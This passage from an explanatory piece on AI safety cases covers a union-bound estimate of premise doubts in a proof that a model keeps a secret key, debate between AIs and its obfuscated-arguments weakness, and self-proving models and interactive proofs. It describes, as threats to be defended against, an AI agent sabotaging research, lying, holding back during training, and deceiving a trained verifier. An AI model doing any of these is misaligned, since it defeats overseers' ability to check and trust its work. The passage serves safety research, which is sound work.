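    (world : W) : H :=
  prevents (sameWeights (faithful (sound accepted))) world
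```

A means that the checker accepted the proof, S that the formal statement is true, V that the verified model keeps K out of its replies, and D that the deployed model does the same. W means that the world model holds, and H that no harm comes from a leak. The arrows mean "implies". The last line applies the premises one after another to reach H.

Lean accepts this theorem, but the five premises appear in it as assumptions. Lean would still accept the theorem if somebody replaced W with an obviously false statement. Writing the argument this way is still useful, because it shows exactly what people have to believe to accept the conclusion, and Lean will reject the proof if the author leaves out a premise the proof needs.

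### Adding up the doubts

Suppose people assign each premise a chance of being false. The numbers below are illustrative. Earlier sections discuss the evidence behind each premise.

| Premise | Chance that it is false | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound | 0.000001 | Every kernel used has a bug that accepts the same false proof |
| The statement is faithful | 0.05 | It covers shorter conversations than people think |
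| The deployed weights are the verified ones | 0.01 | Somebody updates M after the proof |
| The property prevents the harm | 0.05 | M spells out K in riddles |
| The world model holds | 0.10 | Users can see a log file that the model leaves out |

The union bound is a rule that the probability of at least one of several events can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that at least one premise is false is at most

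0.000001 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.210001

This holds whether or not the failures are related. The probability that at least one premise fails would be about 0.196 if the failures were independent. It would be 0.10, the weakest premise's own chance of failing, if they overlapped as much as possible.

A perfect checker would reduce the limit from 0.210001 to 0.21. Halving the doubt about the world model would reduce it to about 0.16. Even a checker 10,000 times less reliable, with a 1% chance of failure, would raise it only to 0.22. So once several good kernels have accepted a proof, a research group that wants a stronger argument should work on the other premises.

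The proof lowers the limit considerably, even though the checker's share of the total is small. Without the proof, people would have to rely on tests to show that no message makes M print K. If the tests left a 30% chance that such a message exists, the limit would be 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51, because the other four premises would still be necessary. The proof replaces the 0.30 with 0.000001, which brings the limit down to about 0.21.

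The result, 0.21, is an upper limit on the probability that the argument rests on a false premise, not the probability that K leaks, because M might keep K safe even if a premise is false. But people can't use this argument to justify much more than 79% confidence in the conclusion. Dalrymple's sample specification allowed a one in 10,000 chance of harm. For an argument with five equally doubtful premises to meet that standard, each premise would need a failure chance of at most one in 50,000, and only the checker in the table has one that low.

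The numbers come from judgement, and nobody has a good method for deciding whether to assign the world model 0.10 or 0.40. The total also leaves out any premise that the author forgot to state. One such premise is that M's engineers have not left K in a public file. If they had, the fourth premise would be false, but only a careful reader would think of that. Anthropic's claim that its list of threats is sufficient has the same problem.

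### Debate between AIs

Researchers have proposed weaker checks for claims that nobody can state formally. One is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. The researchers hope that lying will be a losing strategy, because a lie is easier to expose than to defend.

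Debate can let a judge evaluate work that is too long to read. Suppose an assistant's analysis has 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. The assistant states its result at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half, and after ten rounds they reach a single step, which the judge can check.

Debate works only if the opponent can find the mistake. An AI might split a false claim into 1,024 plausible steps, and nobody, including its opponent, may be able to tell which one is wrong. The opponent may then lose the debate even if it knows the conclusion is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

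Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a safety case would need if it relied on this method. Their work comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The safety case makes four main claims:

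1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest during use, because training continues.
4. The situations in which people use the agent can tolerate some errors.

The first claim requires evidence that the agent didn't hold back during training. An agent could influence what it learns by never trying certain winning strategies, because it would then never be rewarded for them. The second claim requires human judges who are right often enough and a solution to obfuscated arguments. In TASTE, experienced researchers often disagreed about proposals, which gives some reason for concern about the judges. Buhl and colleagues present their work as a sketch and list the research problems that remain.

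If all four claims held, people would have good reason to trust the agent's work as a whole, but no guarantee about any one answer. Suppose an agent is honest in 99.9% of 10,000 answers. The ten dishonest answers may do little damage if people repeat important experiments before acting on the results. But if the agent falsely reports in one of them that the filter for the secret key K is on, K could leak at once. A single leak is enough to make K public, so the fourth claim fails for K unless other safeguards can catch the error.

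### Models that prove individual answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) protect individual answers by training a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier, a fixed program V, that the answer is right. Like a proof checker, V must be sound however clever or dishonest the model is, although it may have a very small probability of error.

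Their test case was the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, the model answers 6 and adds the numbers −1 and 3. V then checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 6. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 6, and V can accept the answer without trusting the model.

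An ordinary small transformer gave the right answer for nearly all pairs of numbers but couldn't prove any of its answers. Training on successful proofs raised the share of answers the model could prove to about 60%, and training on proofs that also showed the intermediate steps raised it to 96%. V rejects the model's proofs for the other 4%, so the user gets no verified answer in those cases but never gets a wrong answer marked as correct.

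The guarantee covers every input, but somebody must first write a verifier, V, that checks the right thing. A proof kernel is one such verifier. People can also write verifiers for many calculations, but nobody can write one that checks whether a research proposal is worthwhile or whether a monitor would recognise sabotage. V's soundness is also a premise like the first one in the secret-key argument, so the doubts about the other four premises remain.

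V can also ask questions, in what computer scientists call an interactive proof. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she is convinced that the colours differ, without having seen a written proof.

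Interactive proofs could help check claims about neural networks. A true property of a network may have no proof short enough to check, but computer scientists showed around 1990 that a fast verifier can use random questions to confirm many claims that have no known short proof. For verification problems like those of ReLU networks, the AI answering the questions may still have to do an impractical amount of work, because the known methods make the checking easier but not the search.

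Later work tries to remove the need to write V by hand. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) trains the verifier along with the models that try to convince it. One of its tests is whether a weaker language model can find out from stronger ones if a piece of code contains a bug. This extends the idea to questions for which nobody has an exact checking procedure. But a trained verifier is a neural network, and a dishonest model may find an argument that fools it. Anyone using one to decide whether M's code protects K would have to estimate its error rate, and a rate measured on test questions might not hold against a model trying to deceive it.
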